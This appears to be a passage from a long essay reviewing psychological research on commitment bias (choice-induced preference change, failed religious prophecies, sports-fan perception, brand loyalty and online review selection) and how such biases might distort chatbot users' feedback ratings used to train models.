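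Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also suggested that a short filler task before the essay could have weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues replied that dissonance would then disappear from most of everyday life, because people are almost always doing something beforehand. Their argument also applies to chatbot users, who mostly rate answers in the middle of other work. If a few minutes of distraction can remove the effect, it would have little influence on their ratings.

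### Liking what one has chosen

Jack Brehm's 1956 experiment is closer to choosing a chatbot. He had 225 women rate eight household products, such as toasters, then let each woman choose one of two to take home and asked for the ratings again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen product and fall for the rejected one, especially when the woman had found the two about equally attractive. Psychologists call this widening gap the spreading of alternatives, and for half a century they treated it as evidence that choosing something makes people like it more.

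Chen and Risen showed that the gap between ratings of the chosen and rejected items can widen even if nobody's liking changes. Suppose 100 people rate two posters, and everyone gives both a 7 out of 10. Ratings are a little unreliable, and each person actually likes one poster at 8 and the other at 6. When they each choose a poster to take home, 80 pick the one they prefer and 20 hastily pick the other. Then they rate the posters again, this time accurately.

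Among the 80, the chosen poster rises from 7 to 8 and the rejected one falls from 7 to 6, so the gap widens by 2 points in favour of the chosen one. Among the other 20, it moves by 2 points in the opposite direction. The average spread is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2 points.

A researcher would conclude that choosing had changed people's preferences, although everyone liked each poster as much as before. For most of them, the choice had revealed which poster they already preferred.

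The same mistake can affect studies that count choices. In 2007, Egan, Santos and Bloom gave four-year-olds a choice between two items they had rated equally, then a choice between the rejected item and a third with the same rating. The children took the rejected item only 37% of the time, against 53% among children who had made no first choice. Chen and Risen illustrate the problem with a child who picks an apple over a banana and then chooses between the banana and a cherry. The child probably ranks the fruits apple–banana–cherry, apple–cherry–banana or cherry–apple–banana. The cherry ranks above the banana in two of these three orders, so if the orders are equally likely, the child should pick the banana only a third of the time, even if the child's tastes never change.

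Chen and Risen had 80 people rank fifteen art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half made this choice between the two rankings, and half made it after the second, when it could no longer affect their rankings. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, and the difference between the groups was not significant. In a second experiment, 100 people knew they would receive the print they chose. The averages were 1.94 and 0.94 places (p = 0.06 for the difference), so about half of the apparent effect of choosing in this experiment also appeared in people who had not yet chosen.

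Chen and Risen also offered a general proof. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that the proof is incorrect as stated, though it can be saved in a particular case. Their objection does not affect the art print results, which a simulation also supports. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated people whose true preferences never changed and whose ratings contained random error. Hard choices produced a clear spread and easy choices almost none, as dissonance theory predicts, even though the simulated people experienced no dissonance.

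One way around the problem is to give people a choice that cannot reflect their existing tastes. Sharot and colleagues told people they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but the screen showed only strings of nonsense letters. People still came to like the destinations they believed they had picked. When a computer made the choice for them, their preferences did not change.

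Izuma and Murayama pooled four comparisons that avoided the artefact and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier meta-analysis of the traditional design had found an effect of 0.61. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) later pooled experiments free of the artefact and also concluded that choosing changes preferences. So the effect is real but probably less than half as large as psychologists used to think. With an effect of 0.26, about 60% of people who had made a choice would be above the average for people who had not.

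That figure covers both the rise of the chosen item and the fall of the rejected one. A chatbot company usually collects ratings only of its own product, so it would see only part of the effect. How long the effect lasts is also unclear. Sharot and colleagues tested people again after three years, but Izuma and Murayama note that Sharot's team did not report a significant difference from the control condition. The control condition was also a poor match, because people made the control choices three years later than the others.

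The artefact could easily mislead a company. Suppose a user tries two chatbots, gives both a 7, subscribes to one and rates it 8 a month later. The subscription may have made her more generous, or she may have slightly preferred that chatbot from the start, as her choice suggests. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could assign people to chatbots at random, or compare her ratings with those of someone who rated both chatbots twice before choosing.

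### Self-perception, the rival explanation

Daryl Bem argued in the 1960s that all of these results could be explained without dissonance. According to his self-perception theory, people often work out what they think by looking at what they do, much as an outsider would. To an observer, a student paid only $1 to call a task interesting seems to mean it, and the student draws the same conclusion. The subscriber might likewise reason, without feeling any unease, that since she uses the chatbot every day, she must think it is good.

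The results of the large replication don't fit either theory neatly. The two groups of students who argued for the policy felt more conflicted (2.61 and 2.66 on a five-point scale) than students who wrote about other policies (1.89). Vaidis and colleagues take this as evidence against self-perception, which involves no inner conflict. But in the group that freely argued for the policy, students who felt more conflicted ended up less favourable to it. If discomfort drives people to change their minds, one might expect the reverse. Perhaps the firmest opponents felt the most conflict and were also the hardest to persuade, but the study was not designed to settle the matter.

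Self-persuasion is a simpler possibility. Students who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find some of them convincing. Self-persuasion might also help explain why Staw found escalation but Białek and colleagues, who left out the written justification, did not. If so, putting a case into words may matter more than having chosen freely.

In 1977, Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed that dissonance applies when people act clearly against their opinions, and self-perception applies when their actions are roughly in line with what they already think. Most people who use a chatbot every day presumably think it is fairly good, so on this view self-perception would explain their ordinary ratings. Dissonance would apply when the chatbot badly disappoints them.

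The two theories therefore predict different patterns of ratings. If the subscriber infers her opinion from her habits, she should be a little lenient with every answer, and reminding her how many hours she has spent with the chatbot might raise her next rating. If she is protecting herself from discomfort, she should be more generous mainly after failures that she notices, and most generous when she has most to regret. She would then underreport failures, but her ratings of good answers would change little. Under either theory, the company would receive some positive ratings that the answers did not deserve.

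### Prompts, personas and long histories

The effect of choosing is the easiest of these findings to apply to AI users, because it held up after a serious correction and people do choose one chatbot over similar ones. The effect should be small, a quarter of a standard deviation, so it would matter most for borderline answers and is unlikely to turn a thumbs-down into a thumbs-up when an answer is plainly useless.

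There is also fairly good evidence that arguing for something makes people think better of it, whatever the cause, so it makes sense to pay attention to users who have written a recommendation, answered a colleague's doubts or made the case for an office subscription. The replication gives no reason to exempt people who had little choice. An employee required to write a page on the benefits of the company chatbot might come to think a little better of it, much as a volunteer might.

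The evidence on effort is weaker, and it may not apply to feedback on a model's answers. A user who spends weeks refining a prompt or inventing a persona (a character for the chatbot to play) has made the prompt or persona, not the model behind it. The IKEA effect would lead her to overvalue what she made, but her thumbs-up rates a particular answer, and the company may use that rating to train a model for everyone. Some of her fondness for the persona could carry over to the answer. Her attachment could also make her judge the model more harshly, if she credits her prompt with the good answers and blames the model for the bad ones.

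A long history of conversations is the hardest case to judge. It builds up gradually, with no single moment of choice or painful effort, so self-perception seems to fit it better than dissonance does. But the participants in these experiments heard one dull discussion or built one box, whereas a long-term user has weeks of further experience that could correct a mistaken opinion.

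## Studies of religious groups whose predictions failed

In the experiments on effort and choice, people committed a few minutes or an hour. Some religious believers have given up jobs, savings and friendships because they believed something would happen on a predicted date, and it didn't. Researchers have studied such groups since the 1950s to find out what heavily invested people do when events prove them wrong.

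### The night the saucers did not come

In 1954, Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that beings from other planets were guiding her hand as she wrote. The messages warned that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and promised that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Shortly before the predicted flood, the university dismissed him for pressing the beliefs on others.

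Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. The psychologists expected deeply committed members who had fellow believers around them to keep their belief when the flood failed to come. They also expected these members to recruit harder, since each convert would be a further sign that they had been right.

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that no saucer arrived, and that early in the morning Martin received a message saying the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had been refusing interviews then contacted the press themselves.

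Festinger published his general theory of cognitive dissonance a year later, and Martin's group became its most famous illustration. Some New Testament scholars used the same idea to explain why the first Christians preached so eagerly after the crucifixion. Scholars of new religions cited the book as evidence that groups outlive failed predictions. The story also inspired a novel and stage plays.

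### Kelly's case against the book

*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) argues that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew they were. The paper draws on UFO magazines of the time and a recently unsealed box of research notes in Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan.

The book's argument requires that recruiting was rare before the failed date and common afterwards. But a UFO magazine printed Charles Laughead's letters about the flood in September and October 1954, and the first letter announced a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings. Martin's messages told her to spread the news, and local parents' groups objected to her contact with children. Riecken wrote on 18 December that newspaper publicity had "led to a great deal of proselytizing". The expected saucers had already failed to arrive once by then, so a defender of the book could count this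 proselytizing as a reaction to failure, but the magazine letters and Martin's planned book predate that failure by months.

Kelly also disputes the account of what happened next. An observer who arrived on Christmas Day saw no sign of recruiting, and the group soon broke up. In 1955, Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Within two years, she told an Arizona newspaper that no one could know the hour of a cataclysm. She went on teaching for decades as Sister Thedra, and Kelly found no defence of the flood prediction in the 24 volumes of her teachings that her followers later compiled.

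The most damaging material concerns the researchers' own behaviour. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him that no one was to contradict him, and Riecken noted that he could probably have taken over the movement. When the saucers failed to come, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and left the house. Charles Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help, and Laughead answered, "I've given up just about everything. I've cut every bridge." He said he could not afford to doubt. This is a very clear statement of self-justification, but Laughead made it to comfort a psychologist who was pretending to be a wavering believer. Martin wrote the message about the light only after Riecken had gone back inside and announced that his doubts had gone.

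The paid observers also strengthened the group's beliefs. One of them, Elizabeth Williams, told the Laugheads that she had dreamed of a luminous man rescuing her from a flood, and Martin took the story as independent confirmation. According to Discover magazine, the group had perhaps ten core members and twenty looser sympathisers, with at least four investigators among them. The researchers therefore supplied some of the social support that, according to their theory, believers needed.

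### What Kelly may overstate

In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas accepts that the study had ethical problems but thinks Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting. He notes that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO beliefs after the flood failed to come, and he thinks the study's flaws do less damage to the idea of cognitive dissonance than Kelly believes. *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) had already criticized scholars for judging the book solely by whether disappointed believers recruited others.

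Kelly found no record that the Laugheads ever formally recanted, and reports that they later joined Martin in Latin America to study messages from aliens. Kelly does not count this as belief surviving the failed flood prediction, because people can believe in aliens without believing in the flood.

Martin's recantation is also ambiguous, because someone who claims never to have expected a physical rescue is changing the story rather than admitting a mistake. Charles Laughead suggested to the same magazine that perhaps "our spirits" had been lifted, which other scholars would take as a sign that a believer is reinterpreting the prediction to avoid admitting it failed. The archive is convincing evidence that the group had already been recruiting, that it dissolved and that Riecken influenced what happened that night. It is weaker evidence of what Martin and the Laugheads privately thought,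 or of deliberate deceit in the book. Dissonance theory has to be judged on its laboratory evidence, which does not depend on Martin.

If the Laugheads did stop believing in the flood but still believed in the aliens, the subscriber might similarly accept that the 60-day tax deadline was wrong and still think the chatbot is excellent. She could then give that answer a thumbs-down and the product five stars, so a study of commitment bias has to specify whether it measures judgments of individual answers or of the product.

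### Believers in fallout shelters

*When the Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) is a study of a small sect in Missoula, Montana, which researchers joined about a month before its predicted disaster. The sect was an offshoot of the Baha'i faith, whose main body disowned it. Its leader, a chiropractor named Leland Jensen, had announced that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. About 150 people in four states planned to enter fallout shelters.

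Festinger and his colleagues had listed five conditions under which believers should respond to failure with more conviction and more recruiting, and Jensen's sect met all of them:

- Members held the belief with deep conviction.
- They had acted on it in ways that were hard to undo. Many had built shelters at great expense or run up debts, and some had moved almost 2,000 miles.
- The prediction was specific enough to be refuted.
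- Its failure was undeniable.
- Members had the support of fellow believers.

The theory's predictions failed anyway. About 80 people had come to the sect's communal meal on the eve of the predicted war. The next one, in mid-May, drew 36, and attendance had fallen to 11 by late September. Recruiting had been central to members' lives before April, but when Jensen brought a box of his books in May and urged everyone to teach more than ever, nobody took a copy.

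The drop in attendance exaggerates the loss of faith, however. Some of the original 80 were friends and relatives who knew little about the teachings, and some members stayed away because they were exhausted or had quarrelled. Six months after the predicted date, the researchers could find only four people in Missoula who had stopped believing in Jensen, although three of those had been central figures. Elsewhere, the whole Arkansas group and most believers in Colorado and Wyoming had rejected him. The numbers for those states are rough because they rest on eight interviews.

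Heavy investment therefore did not reliably protect belief, but the study does not rule out an effect. Almost everyone at the May meal had been very active in the sect, so the most invested people were the most likely to keep coming. Their sacrifices may have made them stay, or they may have sacrificed more because they already believed more strongly.

Balch and colleagues put more weight on social circumstances. Jensen's followers were scattered when the predicted hour passed. They heard no prompt explanation from him and never had to face reporters together. Martin, by contrast, explained her failed prediction within hours to people gathered in one house. This comparison relied on the account in *When Prophecy Fails*, so it may credit Martin with leadership that partly came from Riecken.

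A Pentecostal group that Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described in 1962 reacted differently again. Expecting a nuclear attack, 135 people went into shelters, and 103 stayed for 42 days. *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (Melton, 1985) retells how the group's prophet then asked whether they had had victory, and they answered together that they had. They reread the recorded prophecies and decided that none had predicted an imminent attack and that God had been testing them. They made no special effort to recruit.

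Kelly cites the group Hardyck and Braden studied as one whose conviction did not last, but Melton and Balch's team both describe its members as firm in their faith. Balch's team still distrusts the evidence because it came from interviews held afterwards. In Montana, people who had presented themselves as true believers before the date later insisted that they had always been sceptical, and some took months to admit how shaken they had been. Such changes in people's accounts can make belief look stronger or weaker than it was. This is a reason to prefer chatbot ratings given at the time of a mistake to surveys that later ask long-term users how they reacted.

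The Jehovah's Witnesses have survived several failed predictions. According to Kelly, two studies found that these failures reduced recruiting. One was Joseph Zygmunt's 1970 review of the Witnesses' history, and the other was Richard Singelenberg's 1989 study of Dutch Witnesses, who had expected the end in 1975. Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, argues that the Witnesses' organisation does not see prophecy as Festinger did, as a prediction that may fail. The organisation has changed its calculations about the last days several times. Of the studies described here, only *When Prophecy Fails* found that recruiting rose after a first failure, and its evidence is now the most in doubt.

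### Twenty failed dates

Jensen's sect kept making predictions, so researchers could study the effects of repeated failure. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) counts twenty predicted dates up to 1995, most of them set by Jensen's deputy, Neal Chase. Much as Festinger would have expected, the two leaders responded to each failure by issuing press releases, giving interviews and insisting that they had been right. In 1994, Chase claimed that the sect had "a 100 percent track record".

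Ordinary members gradually stopped caring about the predicted dates. They built no more shelters, and those who had lived through the failures of the 1980s were the least likely to take a new prediction seriously. Most still believed in Jensen's mission, but they had turned their attention to meetings, teaching and the sect's internal politics. Members who left in the 1990s usually did so over doctrine or because the leadership intruded into their private lives.

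Someone who has publicly championed a chatbot is in a position a little like Chase's. Many other long-term users may be more like the ordinary members. They might have learned that the chatbot is unreliable about dates, so they check dates elsewhere and no longer think the errors are worth reporting. They would report fewer failures than newcomers, even though their opinion of the answers would be accurate.

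### Counting only the groups that survived

Melton argues that failed predictions seldom destroy religious groups, because members also share other beliefs and friendships. His best-known example is the Millerites, perhaps 50,000 Americans who expected Christ to return by October 1844. After the last predicted date passed, a follower named Hiram Edson concluded that Christ had entered a sanctuary in heaven on that date instead of coming to earth. Those who accepted his explanation became the Seventh-day Adventists. A 1999 review by Lorne Dawson also concluded that many groups survive failed predictions.

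Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, replies that this literature suffers from survivorship bias because it draws conclusions from groups that lasted long enough for someone to study them. A group that falls apart within a month may leave no records and no members to interview. Kelly adds that even among documented groups, the most common outcome is that the group dies.

The reviews also seem to have misclassified some cases. Kelly reports that of five groups Melton treats as survivors, two broke up immediately, one lost a large share of its members, and the fate of another cannot be verified. Dawson counted a Canadian group as a survivor although his own source had recorded its end. A more recent movement formed around the American broadcaster Harold Camping's prediction that Christ would return in 2011. Ten years later it had shrunk to a remnant, according to Religion Watch's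 *On/File* (2021).

Nobody has a complete list of groups that predicted a date, so the survival rate is unknown. Melton and Kelly also address partly different questions. Melton accepts that individuals leave while the group carries on, and a church can descend from the minority who stayed. A study of how people react to a failed prediction also has to count those who left.

The Montana sect shows how much a study's findings can depend on which members it reaches. A researcher who visited only Missoula in the autumn of 1980 would have found four defectors and a loyal community, and would have missed that every believer in Arkansas had given up. Balch's team could see both results because it had begun its study before the predicted date and looked for people who had since left.

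A company that analyses ratings only from its current users misses the people who left, as does a study of a religious group that interviews only the remaining members after a prediction fails. Departures could distort the company's results even more, because a disappointed subscriber can switch to a competitor in minutes without losing friends or a purpose in life.

### A missed date and a deniable failure

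Jensen's followers could see that the predicted time had passed and no bombs had fallen. The Universal Link, a spiritual movement that began in England in 1961, had a much vaguer prophecy. A Christlike figure had promised its founder that he would reveal himself "through the medium of nuclear evolution" by Christmas morning 1967. Nothing visible happened. Melton recounts that a year later, one American leader was explaining that great cosmic energies had been pouring out all along and that people had taken the words too literally.

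Melton thinks groups usually save a prediction this way, by replacing an event that anyone could check with one that nobody can. This sometimes works even when the promise was concrete. In 1814, the English prophet Joanna Southcott announced at age 64 that she would bear a holy child, but she died without giving birth. A disciple said the child had gone straight from the womb to heaven, and most of Southcott's followers stayed.

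A vague prediction is easier to explain away, and believers may not see any conflict that needs explaining. Someone who judges a vague prediction generously may therefore simply be hopeful.

The chatbot's answer about the tax deadline would be clearly wrong if the authorities rejected the subscriber's appeal as late. Until then, nothing in her experience contradicts it. Much of what people ask chatbots for is never tested this clearly. If a marketing plan fails, the market may have been bad, and if advice about a quarrel makes matters worse, the user may have followed it clumsily. A user who says "I must have phrased it badly" excuses the chatbot's failure as the Universal Link excused its prophecy's, by claiming that people had taken it too literally, although the user is sometimes right about the prompt.

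Jensen's followers eventually began making excuses in advance. Before the second major prediction, in 1986, some were already saying that he was "only a man" and could be mistaken, and its failure caused none of the confusion seen in 1980. A user who expects every chatbot to make mistakes may be similarly unmoved by an error. That expectation is reasonable as long as the user applies it equally to all chatbots.

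## Studies of sports fans and loyal customers

Sports fans judge both teams by the same rules, so researchers can check whether loyalty changes how strictly fans apply them. Fouls are also comparable to a chatbot's errors, because each is a separate event that a loyal person either marks or doesn't. Loyal customers resemble AI subscribers in that they have paid for something and can praise it, complain about it or leave.

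### Counting fouls in the same film

On 23 November 1951, Princeton beat Dartmouth in a rough game of American football. Princeton's star player broke his nose, a Dartmouth player broke a leg, and each college's student newspaper blamed the other side. For *They Saw a Game* (1954), Hastorf and Cantril showed a film of the game to students from both colleges and asked them to mark every infraction they saw. The table gives the average number marked per student.

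| Viewers | Fouls by Dartmouth | Fouls by Princeton |
|---|---|---|
| 48 Dartmouth students | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 49 Princeton students | 9.8 | 4.2 |

Princeton students saw more than twice as many fouls by Dartmouth as Dartmouth students did. The gap is about 1.2 standard deviations, more than double any gap that Bazerman and colleagues found among people rating an employee they had promoted.

The two groups almost agreed about Princeton's fouls, so Princeton students did not go easier on their own team than their rivals did. They disagreed about Dartmouth's fouls. Either Dartmouth students missed real ones, or Princeton students saw some that weren't there. The officials penalised Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton only 25, which suggests that Dartmouth did foul more and that its students undercounted. But yards are a poor substitute for a count of fouls, and the study had no neutral viewers, so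 it can't establish that Dartmouth students overlooked their own team's fouls.

The samples were also weak. The Dartmouth viewers belonged to two fraternities and saw the film two weeks after the game. The Princeton viewers belonged to two undergraduate clubs and saw it in early January, so they had more time to hear accusations against Dartmouth. Someone who has read that a Dartmouth player deliberately kicked an opponent may look harder for kicks, whichever team they support.

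A Dartmouth alumnus who had heard about all the fouls watched the film and found so few that he wired the college to ask whether someone had cut the important part. He had looked for the fouls and couldn't see them, so he doesn't seem to have been making excuses for his team. But in Kramer and Maas's eye-tracking experiment, people looked at the bad figures and apparently discounted them. This is only one man, but his telegram suggests that loyalty can also affect what people notice.

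A later experiment, *They Saw a Protest* (2012), avoided the problem of weeks of gossip. Dan Kahan and colleagues showed American adults a film of a demonstration, telling some that it was outside an abortion clinic and others that it was outside a military recruitment centre. Viewers' judgments of whether the protesters had obstructed or threatened people depended on whether the supposed cause suited their own values. Because the researchers assigned the stories at random, this is better evidence that sympathy changes what people report seeing, though sympathy with a cause is not the same as investment in it.

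In both studies, the researchers told people to look for misconduct, whereas a chatbot user usually has other work to finish. The students in the football study were also judging a rival. If the Princeton students' count was high because they disliked Dartmouth, the equivalent among chatbot users would be harshness towards a competitor's product, which would not affect how they rate the chatbot they use.

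### Bad news about a favourite brand

*Consumer Response to Negative Publicity* (Ahluwalia, Burnkrant and Unnava, 2000) reports three studies of how people respond to bad news about brands they like and use. The effect of the news depended on how committed people were to the brand, and committed customers were more inclined to argue against the criticism.

The third study tested how a company should reply to bad news about its brand. Customers with little commitment responded better to a direct rebuttal, while committed customers responded better to a reply that made the news less useful for choosing between brands, for instance by pointing out that competitors had the same problem. The subscriber would be making the same argument if she excused her chatbot by saying that other chatbots get tax deadlines wrong too.

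*Enough Is Enough! When Identification No Longer Prevents Negative Corporate Associations* (Einwiller, Fedorikhin and colleagues, 2006) tested whether this protection has a limit. The researchers asked 210 shoppers in San Diego to imagine inheriting $50,000 invested with Conscience Funds, a fictitious company that backed socially responsible businesses. The shoppers read a flier about the company and answered questions about how strongly they identified with it, meaning how far they felt connected to it and shared its values. Each then read one of three newspaper articles about the company's financial results and rated the company on an eleven-point scale.

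| Company's rank among 163 funds | Strong identifiers | Weak identifiers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82nd (average) | 8.48 | 5.78 | 2.70 |
| 117th (poor) | 6.65 | 4.99 | 1.66 |
| Last | 3.19 | 2.72 | 0.47 |

Einwiller and colleagues conclude that identification protected the company from moderately bad news but not from extremely bad news, where the difference between strong and weak identifiers' opinions was no longer statistically significant. But strong identifiers thought much better of the company even when its results were average. Compared with average results, poor results lowered their opinion by 1.83 points and weak identifiers' opinion by only 0.79. Strong identifiers therefore reacted more to the bad news, and still thought better of the company because they had started from a higher opinion.

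That higher opinion may have been biased, since strong identifiers also thought the neutral article was more favorable to the company. Or they may have wanted something different from an investment. After reading about the poor results, one of them wrote that staying with the fund was a good idea for anyone who wanted to support ethical companies. Someone could reasonably prefer that without having a distorted view of the results.

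Severity mattered in other studies too. Liu, Wang and Wu (2009), in *Moderators of the negativity effect*, found that commitment to a retailer softened people's reactions to moderately bad publicity but not to extremely bad publicity. In *Product Recalls and the Moderating Role of Brand Commitment*, Germann, Grewal and colleagues (2014) reported a laboratory experiment and a study of reactions to recall announcements. Commitment softened the response to minor recalls but worsened the response to serious ones. According to Penn State, commitment can also help a company when a recall is ambiguous. Similarly to the reaction to serious recalls, people in Morrison's experiment who had recommended an employee later wanted harsher action when his conduct became terrible.

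"Severe" meant different things in these studies, so they don't give a threshold for deciding whether an error such as a wrong tax deadline is severe. But they make it unlikely that loyalty would protect a chatbot from blame for every kind of failure.

### Loyalty as a reason to complain

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) offers a reason to expect loyal users to report more failures. When a firm or organisation gets worse, an unhappy customer or member can leave ("exit") or try to change it ("voice"). Loyal people are slower to leave, so they have more reason to speak up. A subscriber should therefore be more willing to click thumbs-down than a new user, who can just try another chatbot. The users who protested under the slogan #Keep4o when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model were using voice.

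Hirschman argued that loyalty does not always lead to complaints, because people who have given up a lot to join an organization may resist seeing that it has got worse. Once they notice the decline, they may fight harder than others to improve the organization, to prove that they were right to join. Heavy investment could therefore delay complaints and later make them more forceful.

These two effects could cancel out in a company's data. Suppose 60 of 100 new users notice a wrong deadline and half of them report it. Among 100 comparable subscribers, only 40 notice it, but three-quarters of those report it. Each group sends 30 reports, so a company that counted only reports would find no difference, even though the subscribers were less likely to notice the error and more likely to report it when they did.

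Hirschman also pointed out that the customers who care most about quality may be the first to leave, which could hide any increase in complaints among those who stay.

### When good customers feel betrayed

Jeremy Dorosin was a loyal Starbucks customer until he bought a defective espresso machine there as a friend's wedding present. When the company didn't resolve his complaint to his satisfaction, he took out advertisements in the Wall Street Journal criticising it. *Customer betrayal and retaliation* (Grégoire and Fisher, 2007) uses his story to introduce a survey of 226 air travellers who had complained to the Canadian Transportation Agency after an airline failed to fix a problem. They described their earlier trust in the airline, commitment to it and satisfaction with it, which together measured the quality of the relationship. They also described how fairly the airline had treated them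 and how they had responded.

Travellers who had been on good terms with the airline felt more betrayed than other travellers when they thought both the outcome and the airline's handling of their complaint were unfair. When either seemed fair, they felt relatively little betrayal. Travellers who felt betrayed retaliated more, and their retaliation included abusing staff, warning friends and seeking publicity. Overall, the correlation between relationship quality and retaliation was only −0.04.

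Good relationships were also associated with more demands for reparation, such as asking the airline for a solution or the agency for help reaching a settlement. The correlation was only 0.22, but this result is the closest to Hirschman's prediction. It is also the closest to the case of a user who clicks thumbs-down hoping to get a better chatbot.

How long people had been customers and how often they flew did not significantly predict retaliation or demands for reparation. The chatbot equivalents, account age and usage, are the easiest things for a company to measure. If the same is true of chatbots, a company could find no difference between old and new accounts and still miss a difference between attached and indifferent users.

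The survey cannot show whether loyal customers complain more often, because it covered only people who had complained to the agency and missed loyal customers who let a problem go. Only 12% of those invited returned the questionnaire. They described their earlier feelings from memory after a dispute, and someone who feels cheated may remember having been more devoted than they were. Grégoire and Fisher also acknowledge that most earlier research found that strong relationships protect firms after a failure, the opposite of their "love becomes hate" effect.

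Angry customers may not stay angry long enough to keep complaining. *When Your Best Customers Become Your Worst Enemies* (2014) found that online complainers' desire for revenge faded with time, while their desire to avoid the company grew. A chatbot user who feels betrayed might click thumbs-down repeatedly for a few days and then stop using the product. Live Science's *Anger with Beloved Brands Causes Consumers to Seek Revenge* describes research in which former enthusiasts sometimes became committed to harming a firm. A user with that aim might mark down even correct answers.

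### Early buyers and their reviews

Online shops have far more ratings than any survey, but they don't assign products to customers at random. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, followed the ratings of 2,203 hardback books on Amazon after publication. The average rating fell over time for 71% of the books and rose for 18%. Across all the books, the average after T weeks was approximately

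3.89 + 0.42 × e^(−0.156T) stars.

A typical book therefore began at 4.31 stars and had fallen to 3.98 after ten weeks. Each average included all earlier reviews, so the newest reviews must have averaged even lower.

Li and Hitt explain the fall by who buys first. In their model, each reader has some liking, x, for what is visible before purchase, such as the author's name. The reader discovers the book's quality, q, only by reading it, and may judge it differently from other readers. If the two are correlated, a reader with prior liking x will on average judge the quality to be

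E[q | x] = μ_q + ρ × (σ_q / σ_x) × (x − μ_x),

where μ is an average, σ a standard deviation and ρ the correlation. Suppose readers' judgments have a standard deviation of one star, the correlation is 0.4, and the first buyers are one standard deviation keener than average. Their ratings will be 0.4 stars higher than the average reader's, even if none of them is lenient. Fans buy the book early because they like the author, and it probably does suit them better.

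Li and Hitt's model predicts that ratings will fall more often for prolific authors, who have more fans waiting, and their data show this pattern. But commitment bias would produce the same pattern, since a reader who has bought nine novels by one author might make excuses for a weak tenth. Li and Hitt assume that the reviews are truthful, and they cannot tell from their data whether fans enjoy a book more or forgive more of its flaws. Flaws unrelated to taste, such as missing pages, would make a better test. Leaving out the first five reviews hardly changed the results, so the researchers could rule out the simpler explanation that authors' friends and publishers had written them.

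Early buyers can also be harsher than later ones. Li and Hitt suggest, but did not test, that early buyers of games tolerate defects in unfinished software, while early buyers of some commercial software may be very sensitive to them. A chatbot's first users could include both kinds.

Measuring how much money or time people have spent on a product would not by itself show whether that investment biases their ratings. The game store Steam shows how long each reviewer has played, but people tend to play longer when they like a game. Crowdfunding backers pay before they can try the product, so their pledges cannot reflect enjoyment of it, but they still choose projects that appeal to them. Arkes and Blumer's theatre experiment avoided this problem by choosing at random who paid full price. A chatbot company could similarly give discounts to randomly chosen new subscribers, then compare their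 ratings with those that full-price subscribers give the same answers.

### People who don't bother to review

Amazon's ratings also omit most people with middling opinions. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, found that products typically had many five-star reviews, some one-star reviews and few in between. To get ratings from a less self-selected group, they gave 66 students a music CD and asked them all to rate it, and 60 did. Their average rating was 3.12 stars, compared with 3.54 on Amazon. Only 3% of the students gave it five stars, compared with almost half of the Amazon reviewers, and 7% gave it one star, compared with 17% on Amazon.

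Hu and colleagues attribute the higher average on Amazon to purchasing bias, in which people mostly buy what they expect to like. They attribute the shortage of middling reviews to under-reporting bias, in which people with strong opinions are more likely to write a review. Their term covers silence about any moderate opinion, so it is broader than underreporting of failures. Unlike the students, the Amazon reviewers had bought the CD, so self-justification could also account for some of the higher average. An experiment with one CD cannot show how much of the difference each cause explains.

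Applied to chatbots, their model of reviewing implies that a small change in opinion can produce a large change in clicks. In the model, buyers write a review only if their opinion falls below a lower threshold or above an upper one. Suppose opinions of an answer follow a bell curve, and users click only if their opinion is at least 1.5 standard deviations from the average. Of 1,000 users, about 67 will click thumbs-down and 67 thumbs-up.

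Suppose that investment raises everyone's opinion by a quarter of a standard deviation, about the size of the choice effect that Izuma and Murayama calculated. If the thresholds stay the same, about 40 users will click thumbs-down and 106 will click thumbs-up. The positivity rate, the share of rated conversations with a thumbs-up, rises from 50% to about 73%. A modest bias could thus remove two-fifths of the complaints. The same would happen if the chatbot really suited invested users slightly better, so a big difference in clicks is not evidence of a big bias.

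Experience may change the thresholds too. *Customer Motivation and Response Bias in Online Reviews* (2020) found that hotel guests were more motivated to post extreme and negative ratings, but less so if they were familiar with posting reviews. Long-term chatbot users may be more familiar with the feedback buttons, so their ratings could become milder even if their opinion of the answers stays the same.

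Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2017) found that shoppers try to correct for both kinds of selection when they read reviews, but only partly succeed. A reward model includes no such correction unless its designers add one.

### When a loyal user would report a failure

Attachment is most likely to reduce reports when a failure seems minor or debatable. The subscriber may not learn how serious the wrong deadline was until weeks after she rated the answer, and she is unlikely to find the old conversation and change her thumbs-up. So even if loyal users judge serious failures most harshly, the company may only receive the ratings they gave before they knew a failure was serious.

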